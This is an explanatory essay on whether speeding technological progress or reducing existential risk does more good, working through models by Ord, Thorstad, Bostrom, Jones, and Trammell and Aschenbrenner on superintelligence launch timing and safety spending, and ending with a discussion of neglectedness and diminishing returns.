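Bostrom had already compared speed with safety in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which is about what is lost when technology is developed late. Stars are already burning, and nobody is using most of their energy. He estimated that if people could eventually settle our local supercluster of galaxies, and each star could support ten billion of them, each second of delay would lose about 100 trillion potential lives.

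Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could probably change the date of space settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Ord classifies what Bostrom had in mind as a temporary advancement, because people would settle the galaxies sooner but the stars would still burn out at the same time. It is worth the difference between the peak value and today's value, multiplied by δt, the amount of time by which progress is brought forward. In Bostrom's example, the peak is so high that even one second is worth an enormous amount. But a catastrophe would destroy billions of years at that level, so the size of the loss from delay doesn't show that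 speed should come first.

Bostrom wants superintelligence soon, partly to help against other dangers. That is consistent with this ranking, because speeding up a technology counts as safety in this comparison when it improves the chance of survival.

### Benefits that nobody would have produced later

Ord also considers an *enhancement*, which makes every future year better by a fixed proportion instead of only bringing a benefit forward. Making the whole future 1% better would be worth 1% of V, the same as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%. An enhancement can therefore compete with risk reduction however long the future lasts.

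An improvement is more than an advancement only if nobody would have made it later, which Ord considers a serious challenge for many proposals. Preventing extinction avoids this problem because nobody could reverse extinction later. Saving a species or a work of art from destruction is similar, on a smaller scale. If the species or artwork is worth a fixed amount for each year it exists, its total value grows with the length of the future.

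This is why inevitability matters so much to the argument for putting risk reduction first. The more certain a benefit is to come anyway, the closer work on it is to a pure advancement, and the less the value of that work depends on a long future. Most projects also advance only some things. A cure that arrives a year early does an extra year of good for its patients, as in the earlier formula for a new treatment, but leaves most other things unchanged.

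But some work on benefits might last. Ord's best candidate is improving the values that guide humanity, if those values will at some point become fixed. A campaign to share a new technology's benefits fairly might also have lasting effects if the first arrangements were going to be permanent. If later governments could easily have corrected unfair arrangements, the campaign would be worth much less on this measure.

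### What one has to assume

Ord assumes that value is at least roughly a quantity and that one can add up the value of different times. This fits the view that total wellbeing is what matters, and several rival views. It doesn't fit the view that a future is as good as the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, because the contribution of one century then depends on how well people live in all the others. The graph also leaves out any part of morality that is not about value. Someone may think it wrong to neglect a dying patient for the sake of people who might never exist, and comparing areas under the curve doesn't address that objection.

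Ord gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one. Economists usually discount later benefits, partly because people can invest money and an extra pound means less to someone richer. He replies that these are reasons to discount money, whereas he is measuring value directly. He also rejects impatience as a reason to discount, because people matter equally whenever they live. He cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

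Discounting would change the result a great deal. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the weights on all future years add up to only about 100, so even an endless future with a value of 5 a year would be worth about 500, the same as the 100-year future in the table. Getting the benefit earlier and lowering the risk could then be much closer in value. Counting only people alive now would also shorten the relevant future. But at a 1% rate, a life 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life today. In the Forethought essay, Ord objects that a case for progress built on discounting may amount to taking from the future to benefit the present.

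### Whether progress brings the end closer

Ord leaves open whether humanity's end date is fixed. An asteroid or the dying Sun would arrive at the same time however fast we progressed, but nuclear war or the early exhaustion of resources would probably come sooner if progress sped up. In the Forethought essay, he stresses that he is not calling progress bad. He objects that its advocates rarely ask what will end humanity, a question they cannot answer with historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives.

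One can still weigh the two cases by their probabilities. If the chance that the end date is fixed is *f*, the expected value of an advancement is

(*f* × v_end − v_now)δt

This is positive whenever *f* exceeds v_now divided by v_end. In the example that ratio is only 10%, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance of a fixed end date should welcome the advancement.

A Substack essay, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, argues against Ord. If humanity destroys itself, it probably does so early, while still confined to one planet and badly governed. Futures that end for outside reasons are therefore likely to contain much more value. If the two kinds of future are equally likely, the essay concludes, people should act as if they were in the more valuable kind, where progress helps. It concedes that this argument could fail, because self-destruction might be 15 times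 as likely while the other futures were only 10 times as valuable, or because faster progress might itself make self-destruction more likely.

If humanity would spread across space before a fixed end date, v_end is higher, so an advancement is worth more. But a longer future does not by itself strengthen the case for progress, because the value of an advancement doesn't depend on how long the future is. Anyone who accepts that nearly all the value lies in futures without self-destruction also has a very strong reason to prevent it. The essay may well be right that progress is good on balance, but this doesn't make progress better than risk reduction. Even with a fixed end date, the advancement in the example is worth only 0.09.

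### Speed that lowers the risk

An advancement would be worth far more if it let people skip some danger, a possibility Ord mentions. Suppose each year at the present stage of history carries a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe, and this risk ends once people move past that stage. An advancement of 0.01 years would then spare them a risk of 1 in 100,000. In the million-year future, this is worth 50, more than 500 times the 0.09 from before. It would outweigh the loss of slice A even if all the later dangers came sooner too.

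Hurrying reduces risk only if the danger builds up with time, as the danger of accidental nuclear war does while the arsenals exist. Other dangers come from taking a step, such as building a new kind of weapon. People face these dangers no matter when they take the step, so hurrying doesn't avoid them and may leave people less prepared.

The risk from natural dangers adds up over time, and better technology could protect people from some of them, but the risk is small. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total existential risk at 1 in 6. Getting full protection from natural dangers 0.01 years sooner would avoid a risk of about 1 in 100 million, which a very slight increase in the risks that people create would cancel out.

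Wealth might also reduce risk if richer societies spend more on safety. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, on the Progress Forum, includes an answer that cites a model of this by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. If he is right, we should judge faster growth like any other safety measure, by how much it changes the risk.

Ord thinks that work on progress is most likely to rival risk reduction if it advances some things relative to others, such as defensive technology or collective wisdom. This is close to Bostrom's differential technological development. In the Forethought essay, Ord points out that if advancing everything would be bad, and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse than advancing everything. He thinks those parts might include much of science, technology and economic growth.

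### Thorstad's objection

Ord's simple comparison assumes that people who survive the near-term danger get the whole of V, but they may later face other dangers that are just as bad. The philosopher David Thorstad bases a serious objection on this in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

Suppose that every century carries a 20% risk of extinction and is worth *v* if people survive it. If they survive this century, they get *v* for it and can expect another 4*v* from all the later centuries, or 5*v* in total. The future is therefore worth 0.8 × 5*v* = 4*v*. If somebody halves this century's risk to 10% and leaves the later risks alone, the future is worth 0.9 × 5*v* = 4.5*v*. Cutting the risk by ten percentage points gains only half a century's worth of value, and eliminating this century's risk altogether would gain one century's worth.

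The same is true at other levels of risk. If the risk is 2% per century, survivors can expect 50*v*, so halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005*v* when it is 20%.

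The title of the university's article about the paper, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), contradicts the common assumption that the higher a risk is, the more important it is to reduce. A small cut in risk might even be worth less than ordinary charity. In Thorstad's example, an action that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth gains a trillionth of a century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

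Thorstad also allows later centuries to be better than this one. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, gains 0.1*v* when all centuries are equally good. The gain rises to 0.5*v* if the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, to 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number, and to 60.5*v* if it grows with the cube. Even cutting every century's risk by a tenth gains only about 0.56*v* if value doesn't grow.

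In the version with steady growth, each century is better than the last by *v*. If the dates of the risks don't change, advancing progress by one year makes every century better by 0.01*v*. With a 20% risk per century, people can expect to enjoy this gain for four centuries, so it is worth 0.04*v*. Cutting this century's risk by 0.16 percentage points is worth the same. If the risk were only 0.2% per century, a cut of 0.002 percentage points would match the advancement.

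Pessimism about later centuries therefore lowers the value of both efforts, but lowers the value of risk reduction much more. This weakens Ord's ranking but doesn't reverse it. If he is roughly right that advancing progress by a year would take a year's work by all of humanity, then cutting the risk by 0.16 percentage points is still the better use of resources as long as it takes less work than that.

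### The time of perils

Defenders of risk reduction can reply that the risk is high now but will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might pass through a "time of perils" between inventing the means to destroy themselves and learning to control those means. If humanity gets through this period, it may have a very long and safe future, so surviving the present century is worth a great deal.

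Thorstad calculates how this would change the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. In the table below, the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils and then drops permanently to a lower level.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

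The cut in risk is worth much more than it was under constant risk only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does on the first day, so she might do better to enjoy the time she has.

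Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Pessimists think it is high because people have invented very destructive technologies, and future ones will presumably be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would happen or how much it would help. If all countries acted as one, for instance, a government would consider the whole world's safety instead of just its own people's. But several countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so for them this would make reducing the risk less than 20 times as important.

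Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But pessimists worry most about engineered diseases and uncontrollable AI systems, and Thorstad sees little reason to think a few colonists on Mars would be safe from either. He is also unconvinced by Aschenbrenner's growth model, partly because it treats consumption rather than new technology as the source of danger.

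Thorstad leaves out the important possibility that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the other risks. He says this raises too many questions for one paper. His doubts are therefore less complete for AI than for other dangers, since AI could either cause a catastrophe or make later ones much less likely.

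His doubts seem reasonable, but a person can share them and still value risk reduction highly. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century, and only a 1% chance of a time of perils, in which it falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7*v*, 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay constant. Nearly all the value comes from the unlikely case, as it did with the small chance that a treatment would never have come. The estimate is just as fragile, because nobody can measure that 1% probability. If she lowered it to 1 in 10,000, the time of perils would add almost nothing.

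In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a contributor who knows Thorstad well claims that others had refuted all his important arguments before he made them. This is too harsh. Ord had published both the constant-risk model and a version of the time-of-perils view by 2020, but stating that view earlier does not answer Thorstad's doubts about how the perils would end. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that people often make three mistakes when they calculate the value of reducing existential risk, and that correcting them might lower that value enough to threaten the case for such work.

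He does not conclude that the work is worthless. He has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe, and he allows that some efforts may be cheap and effective enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them, however long humanity lasts.

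## When delay costs lives today

Developing a cure or vaccine sooner saves lives even if somebody was bound to develop it eventually. During the American ban on trials of strep A vaccines, each month's delay to a fully effective vaccine would have led to about 42,000 more deaths.

The case for speed is strongest when a technology might cure almost everything. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks superintelligence could lead to cures for all diseases and to therapies that reverse ageing. If so, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths, roughly 0.75% of the number of people now alive and as many as one would expect from a 0.75% risk of extinction. Ord, who counted a million years of future generations, valued a year of progress at only a one-in-a-million change in the chance of survival. So someone who counts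 only living people would value speed, relative to safety, more than 7,000 times as highly as Ord did.

### If only living people count

In the new paper, Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* perspective, counting the interests of people who already exist and leaving out future generations, who may never exist. The usual reason for this view is that somebody who is never born cannot miss anything. On this view, extinction is about as bad as the deaths of the eight billion people alive today. Bostrom doesn't claim that nothing else matters. In *Astronomical Waste*, he counted future people too and put safety before speed.

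He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, their life expectancy becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

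These figures compare launching now with never launching. If the technology is inevitable, "never" is not an option, and the real choice is between launching now and launching later, when it may be safer. Bostrom's second model covers this choice. People who wait might die before the launch, and people who don't wait face a higher risk from the launch itself. His solution amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

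(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%, or 1 in 40), *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105. The table gives the waiting times Bostrom calculates and the launch threshold from this formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
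|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and when it improves very quickly, people don't need to wait long. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest unless the risk starts very high.

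But his constant death rate makes a short delay look much deadlier than it is. A 2.5% chance of dying each year gives about the right life expectancy, but among eight billion people it would mean some 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the number he cites. Most people now alive will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, which is about 0.75% a year and rises slowly as these people age, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year goes from eight months to about ten years, which is still within most people's lifetimes.

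Bostrom also considers *when* a pause would be most useful. He expects safety to improve fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, and sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before release. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. Safety work cuts this risk by 5% a year until the system exists, then by 70% a year for about four months and by 25% a year for the following year. The best policy is then to pause for about nine months before release. If people could also choose when the system first becomes available, they would do best to skip the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years.

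This is reasonable if Bostrom is right about the burst of progress, and Amodei's view that a pause would achieve much more in 2026 than in 2023 supports him somewhat. But Bostrom assumed the rates, and nobody has yet had such a system to study. Hurrying towards it also risks that nobody will be willing and able to stop at the end. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development towards less careful countries or become a permanent ban, and he says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

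### Who gains from an earlier date

The best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart failure may have no other chance of a long life, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer version. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore strengthens the case for speed. He admits that many old people would accept a later date for the sake of their grandchildren, but notes that the young also care about their parents and grandparents.

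Someone might object that 70 good years are enough and extra centuries add little. If so, the best launch date would be much later, because the old would have little to lose from a failed launch and the young a great deal. Bostrom thinks people find it plausible that 70 years are enough mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value a ninth century.

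In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic said the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would cite it to support acceleration anyway. Someone replied by defending the person-affecting view as one component of a more complicated ethics, not as the correct view. That defence is fair, but even someone who holds the view has to consider what living people want. Many want their children to have children, or humanity to outlive them. For them, extinction is worse than their own death, and a calculation based only on years of life leaves this out.

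### How much risk faster growth is worth

People hope AI will bring much faster economic growth as well as longer lives. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), starts with growth. In his first model, consumption per person grows by 10% a year with AI, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using AI also carries a 1% risk of human extinction, a figure he calls "completely made up". He values a year of life at about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

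At first, another year of AI is worth the risk because it raises consumption by 10%, while a 1% chance of losing a year of life worth six times consumption is an expected loss of only 6%. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

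How soon they reach this point depends on γ (gamma), economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, at a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, wellbeing can only approach a ceiling, however rich people get. They should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they should accept a total risk of only 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all at any of these values of γ.

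In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction but can also reduce deaths from other causes. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
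| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because wellbeing has an upper limit. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) explains that people who already live well do not need "a 4th flat screen TV", but do need more years to enjoy what they have. Halving the death rate provides those years, so it justifies a much larger risk. Dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad for an individual, so only the total chance of dying matters.

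In Jones's model, the certain death of a tenth of the population is exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. He admits that many people would not treat the two alike. Someone who thinks the second is worse, because it could end humanity, should accept less risk than he calculates.

His figures also fall considerably if the benefits are coming anyway. He assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If we count only the health benefit and discount the future at his rate of 1% a year, halving the death rate justifies a 25% risk of extinction if it would never happen otherwise, but only about an 8% risk if medicine would achieve it 20 years later without AI. If the same AI could arrive a year later and be a little safer, the decision depends on the value of having it one year sooner.

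Jones does not model how safety work could lower the risk, though he says it might be best to delay AI until such work stops helping. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post, Houlden extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version some pauses were worthwhile.

### When faster progress lowers the total risk

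Bostrom and Jones mostly treat faster progress as more dangerous. But in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up all technology together will usually make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. Suppose people will spend 20 years at a stage of technology with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and another 20 years at a stage with a 0.5% yearly risk, and will then be safe. The total risk is about 11%. If they move twice as fast, they spend ten years at each stage, and the total risk falls to about 6%. People at the time might see the acceleration as a mistake, because the more dangerous stage would begin ten years earlier.

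Hurrying reduces only dangers that build up with time, which researchers call *state risks*. It does not reduce a *transition risk*, which comes from taking a step, such as running a hazardous experiment for the first time.

The later stages also have to become safe quickly enough to limit the total risk. If some danger persists at every level of technology, a catastrophe will eventually happen no matter how fast technology advances. Stopping would not help in this model either, because people would stay forever at a stage that still carried some risk.

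A further condition is that safety must speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, while other technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely if that technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if people speed it up so much that its dangers outpace the safety measures.

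Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that safety will often keep up with technology as societies get richer. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible government will spend more on protection. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, even if new technology would always raise it without such a policy. Their model improves on the earlier version that Thorstad criticised, because it now treats technology as the source of the danger, but it still requires governments to respond to danger at least moderately well. The December 2025 version of the paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive" and could easily be high.

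This is a good argument against stopping progress altogether. It is a much weaker argument for hurrying superintelligence, because losing control of the first such system looks like a transition risk, and its developers could increase that risk by rushing. But the argument applies to some dangers from weaker AI systems. If criminals can already use these systems to make weapons, and better technology would stop them, delaying that technology prolongs the danger.

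Matt Clancy studies a similar question about science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward a period when more people can cause enormous harm. His model has nine parameters, and he estimates the danger using forecasts from the existential risk persuasion tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity.

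A rough calculation with Jones's values shows that the case for faster science depends heavily on whose forecasts one uses. Suppose that a year's faster science makes everyone 2% richer for the next 40 years but exposes them to one extra year of danger. The gain is 40 × 2%, or 0.8 of a year's consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which is 250 times yearly consumption. A forecaster who expects the dangerous period to kill 0.1% of people a year therefore puts the loss at 0.25 of a year's consumption and should want faster science, while one who expects it to kill 1% a year puts the loss at 2.5 years' consumption and should not. The gain and loss are equal at about 0.3% a year. Including the health benefits of science would raise this threshold, and including the loss of future generations would lower it.

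Clancy also considers whether science might eventually make the dangerous period safer. If so, people might want to hurry through it, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in how much harm they assume waiting does. Bostrom's rule for when to launch shows this because it also works for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. For that person, the danger of waiting is that something other than AI might destroy humanity in the meantime. The table assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20%, that safety work cuts it by 10% a year, and that a successful launch removes the other existential risks.

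| What counts as a loss from waiting | Yearly chance | Launch once the risk is below | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living person's death, at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| A living person's death, at actual rates | 0.75%, rising | About 7% | About 10 years |
| An existential catastrophe from another cause | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The 0.1% in the last row is only an illustration, but the existential risk from other causes is surely much lower than an individual's chance of dying. So someone who counts future generations can accept all Bostrom's facts about AI and still want to wait decades longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, uses a similar model and concludes that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who value only their own survival should accept higher risks. A technique that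 makes AI safer might therefore persuade a selfish developer to launch sooner, at a risk that is still too high for everyone else.

γ has a large effect in Jones's first model because the benefit in that model is consumption. Bostrom also assumes that extra years become less valuable as lives get longer, but only slightly, so his results change much less. Unless γ is close to 1, Jones finds large risks acceptable only if AI also lengthens people's lives, which is the main benefit in Bostrom's models too. A crucial empirical question is therefore how much AI would lengthen lives, and how much sooner it would do so than other medical research.

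Discounting the future can favor either speed or caution. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% changes the best policy from launching at once to waiting 29 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best policy is again to launch at once. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI only makes people richer, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. The 91% figure deserves little trust because it depends on longer lives continuing to increase the population and on the death rate never falling without AI. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling people's lifespans justifies a risk of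 up to 50%.

### Going faster and spending more on safety

Even if it would be better for a technology to arrive sooner, additional effort may still do more good by making it safer than by speeding it up. A patient who is right to have a dangerous operation this week would still pay a lot for a better surgeon. Jones, for example, uses the same high value of life to defend some large gambles on AI and to argue for spending heavily on making AI safer.

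In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that American policymakers assign to a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head. If the risk would arise over the next 20 years, removing it would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a roughly 0.3% mortality risk from Covid-19.

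The 5% is worth paying only if it removes the whole risk, so Jones also models how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Klement reports in a newsletter article, *Preventing the terminator scenario*, that the best amount is 8.3% of GDP in one of these cases, where spending can halve the risk from AI, and 5.9% in another, where it can remove only a fifth of a larger risk. If future generations are given weight, the best amount can reach 29.5%. The person-affecting view gives the strongest reason to hurry, but it also supports spending far more on safety than a focus on speed alone would suggest.

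These amounts are totals, so a funder can't use them to work out what the next million dollars would achieve. A society might be right to spend 1% of GDP on safety and still have no useful project for the first billion, if nobody knew how to make AI safer. Jones has to assume how effective the spending would be, which is at least as uncertain as the risk itself.

Safety work can also bring the benefits forward. In Bostrom's table, if the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, people should wait 9.4 years before launching. If the work halves the risk each year, they should wait 3.9 years, and they launch at a risk of about 3% instead of 19%. A patient who wants a cure as soon as the risk is worth taking therefore has a reason to support safety research. The exception is when safety is improving too slowly to justify any wait, because faster progress can then make waiting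 worthwhile. In the same example, raising the yearly improvement from 1% to 10% changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 9.4 years, although people's life expectancy still rises.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also allows more safety spending at the same rate of growth. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter objects that hurrying may fail if the most dangerous stage still lies ahead and is dangerous enough. People could instead make that stage less dangerous by spending a larger share of their resources on safety, without slowing down. This seems right, and it is closer to what a safety funder does than choosing between fast and slow growth is.

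Bostrom's assumptions also let us compare the value of speed and safety. Suppose the risk at launch is 20% and people die at the actual rate of 0.75% a year. Launching a year earlier then adds about seven years to the average living person's life expectancy, while lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years. A project that brings the launch forward by one day is therefore worth about as much as one that lowers the risk by 1 in 70,000.

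Suppose further that companies spend $500 billion a year on AI and that progress is proportional to spending. This assumption favors spending on speed, because extra money usually achieves less than the money before it. Another $1 billion would then bring the launch forward by about three-quarters of a day. Spending that $1 billion on safety would do as much good for people now alive if it lowered the risk by only about 1 in 100,000.

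## How neglectedness is turned into marginal impact

Nobody can look up how much another $1 billion of safety spending would lower the risk from AI. People choosing between causes often face this difficulty, and many respond by estimating a few simpler quantities, including how much money a problem already receives.

The best-known method judges problems by their importance, their tractability (how easily people can make progress on them) and their neglectedness. It comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula:

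good done per extra unit of resources = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra unit)

The factors on the right stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The formula multiplies and divides once by both the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, so these cancel, leaving the good done per extra unit of resources. The formula is therefore true by definition, and it is useful only if the separate factors are easier to estimate than the good done per extra unit.

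Suppose that curing a disease would save 100,000 years of healthy life, so solving 1% of the problem would save 1,000 years. People already spend $10 million a year on it, and a 1% increase in spending would solve another 0.1% of the problem. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it would save 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 100 years of healthy life. If people were spending $1 billion a year, the same $100,000 would be an increase of only 0.01% and, with the other factors unchanged, would save one year.

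If a problem already receives *R* units of resources, one more unit increases them by the fraction 1/*R*, so the last factor is 1/*R* for any problem.

80,000 Hours defines tractability as the share of the remaining problem that would be solved by doubling the direct effort on it. It scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold increase, so users can add the scores instead of multiplying. A problem that receives $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion scores 4. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another only if their total scores differ by at least 4 points, a hundredfold difference. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it doesn't believe the true differences are that large.

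The result also depends on where one draws the boundary of a problem. Someone could treat helping one particular poor person as a separate problem, find that nobody is helping her, and conclude that the problem is infinitely neglected. Cutting a problem into ten equal parts should not change the result, since each part has a tenth of the importance and receives a tenth of the money. The comparison goes wrong if someone counts the importance of the whole problem but only the money going to one part. 80,000 Hours warns against this and assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

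People also make progress on a problem while working on something else. Few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, but much biomedical research contributes to understanding them. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect work out of its neglectedness score and gives the problem a lower tractability score instead, because other people will already have tried many of the promising ideas. This is consistent, but the spending figure is easy to measure partly because the hard judgement about indirect work is left to the tractability score.

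### Why each doubling might achieve the same amount

If people take the best opportunities first, later money achieves less than earlier money. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical reason to expect progress to grow with the logarithm of resources.

Suppose a research field contains thirty equally valuable problems. Ten cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost about $10 million each and ten cost about $100 million each. Researchers start with the easiest, so the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Solving each group does the same amount of good but costs ten times as much as solving the one before. On average, every doubling of total spending therefore adds about the same amount of progress.

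If progress is *k* ln *R*, where *R* is the resources in a field, one more unit of resources adds *k*/*R*. A field with twice the resources then makes half as much progress from the next dollar. Doubling resources adds the same amount of progress at every size, so the neglectedness factor contains the whole effect of crowding.

Cotton-Barratt's argument requires that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over a wide range, that difficulty and benefit are mostly unrelated, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the others. He also examines what happens if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. In his example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. With logarithmic returns, the next unit of work should be worth half as much after 2,000 units as after 1,000, but if researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved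 problems, the value of the next unit falls only by a factor of about 1.4. He thinks this is partly because his imaginary field runs out of problems, whereas work in a real field usually raises new questions.

The historical evidence fits the logarithm fairly well. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Newly approved drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that other factors may have held them back. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in new fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total, so returns declined much more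 slowly. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

He illustrates the rule with medical research. If investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in investment adds about 0.6 months. A doubling would then add about 14 months.

Cotton-Barratt's rule is based on all the resources ever put into a field, but 80,000 Hours scores annual spending. Suppose two fields each receive $10 million a year, one for the past 30 years and the other for just one year. They get the same neglectedness score, although the older field has received 30 times as much money and has probably used up many more of its easy opportunities.

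### How much depends on the curve

Progress might instead grow in proportion to resources raised to the power *a*. When *a* is 1, every dollar achieves as much as the one before. When *a* is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of resources. As *a* approaches 0, the relative value of the next dollar in different fields approaches what it would be under logarithmic returns.

With this curve, the next dollar's value is proportional to *R*^(*a*−1). If two problems are otherwise alike but one has 1,000 times the resources, the next dollar does 1,000^(1−*a*) times as much good on the problem with fewer resources.

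| Returns | Advantage if resources differ 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
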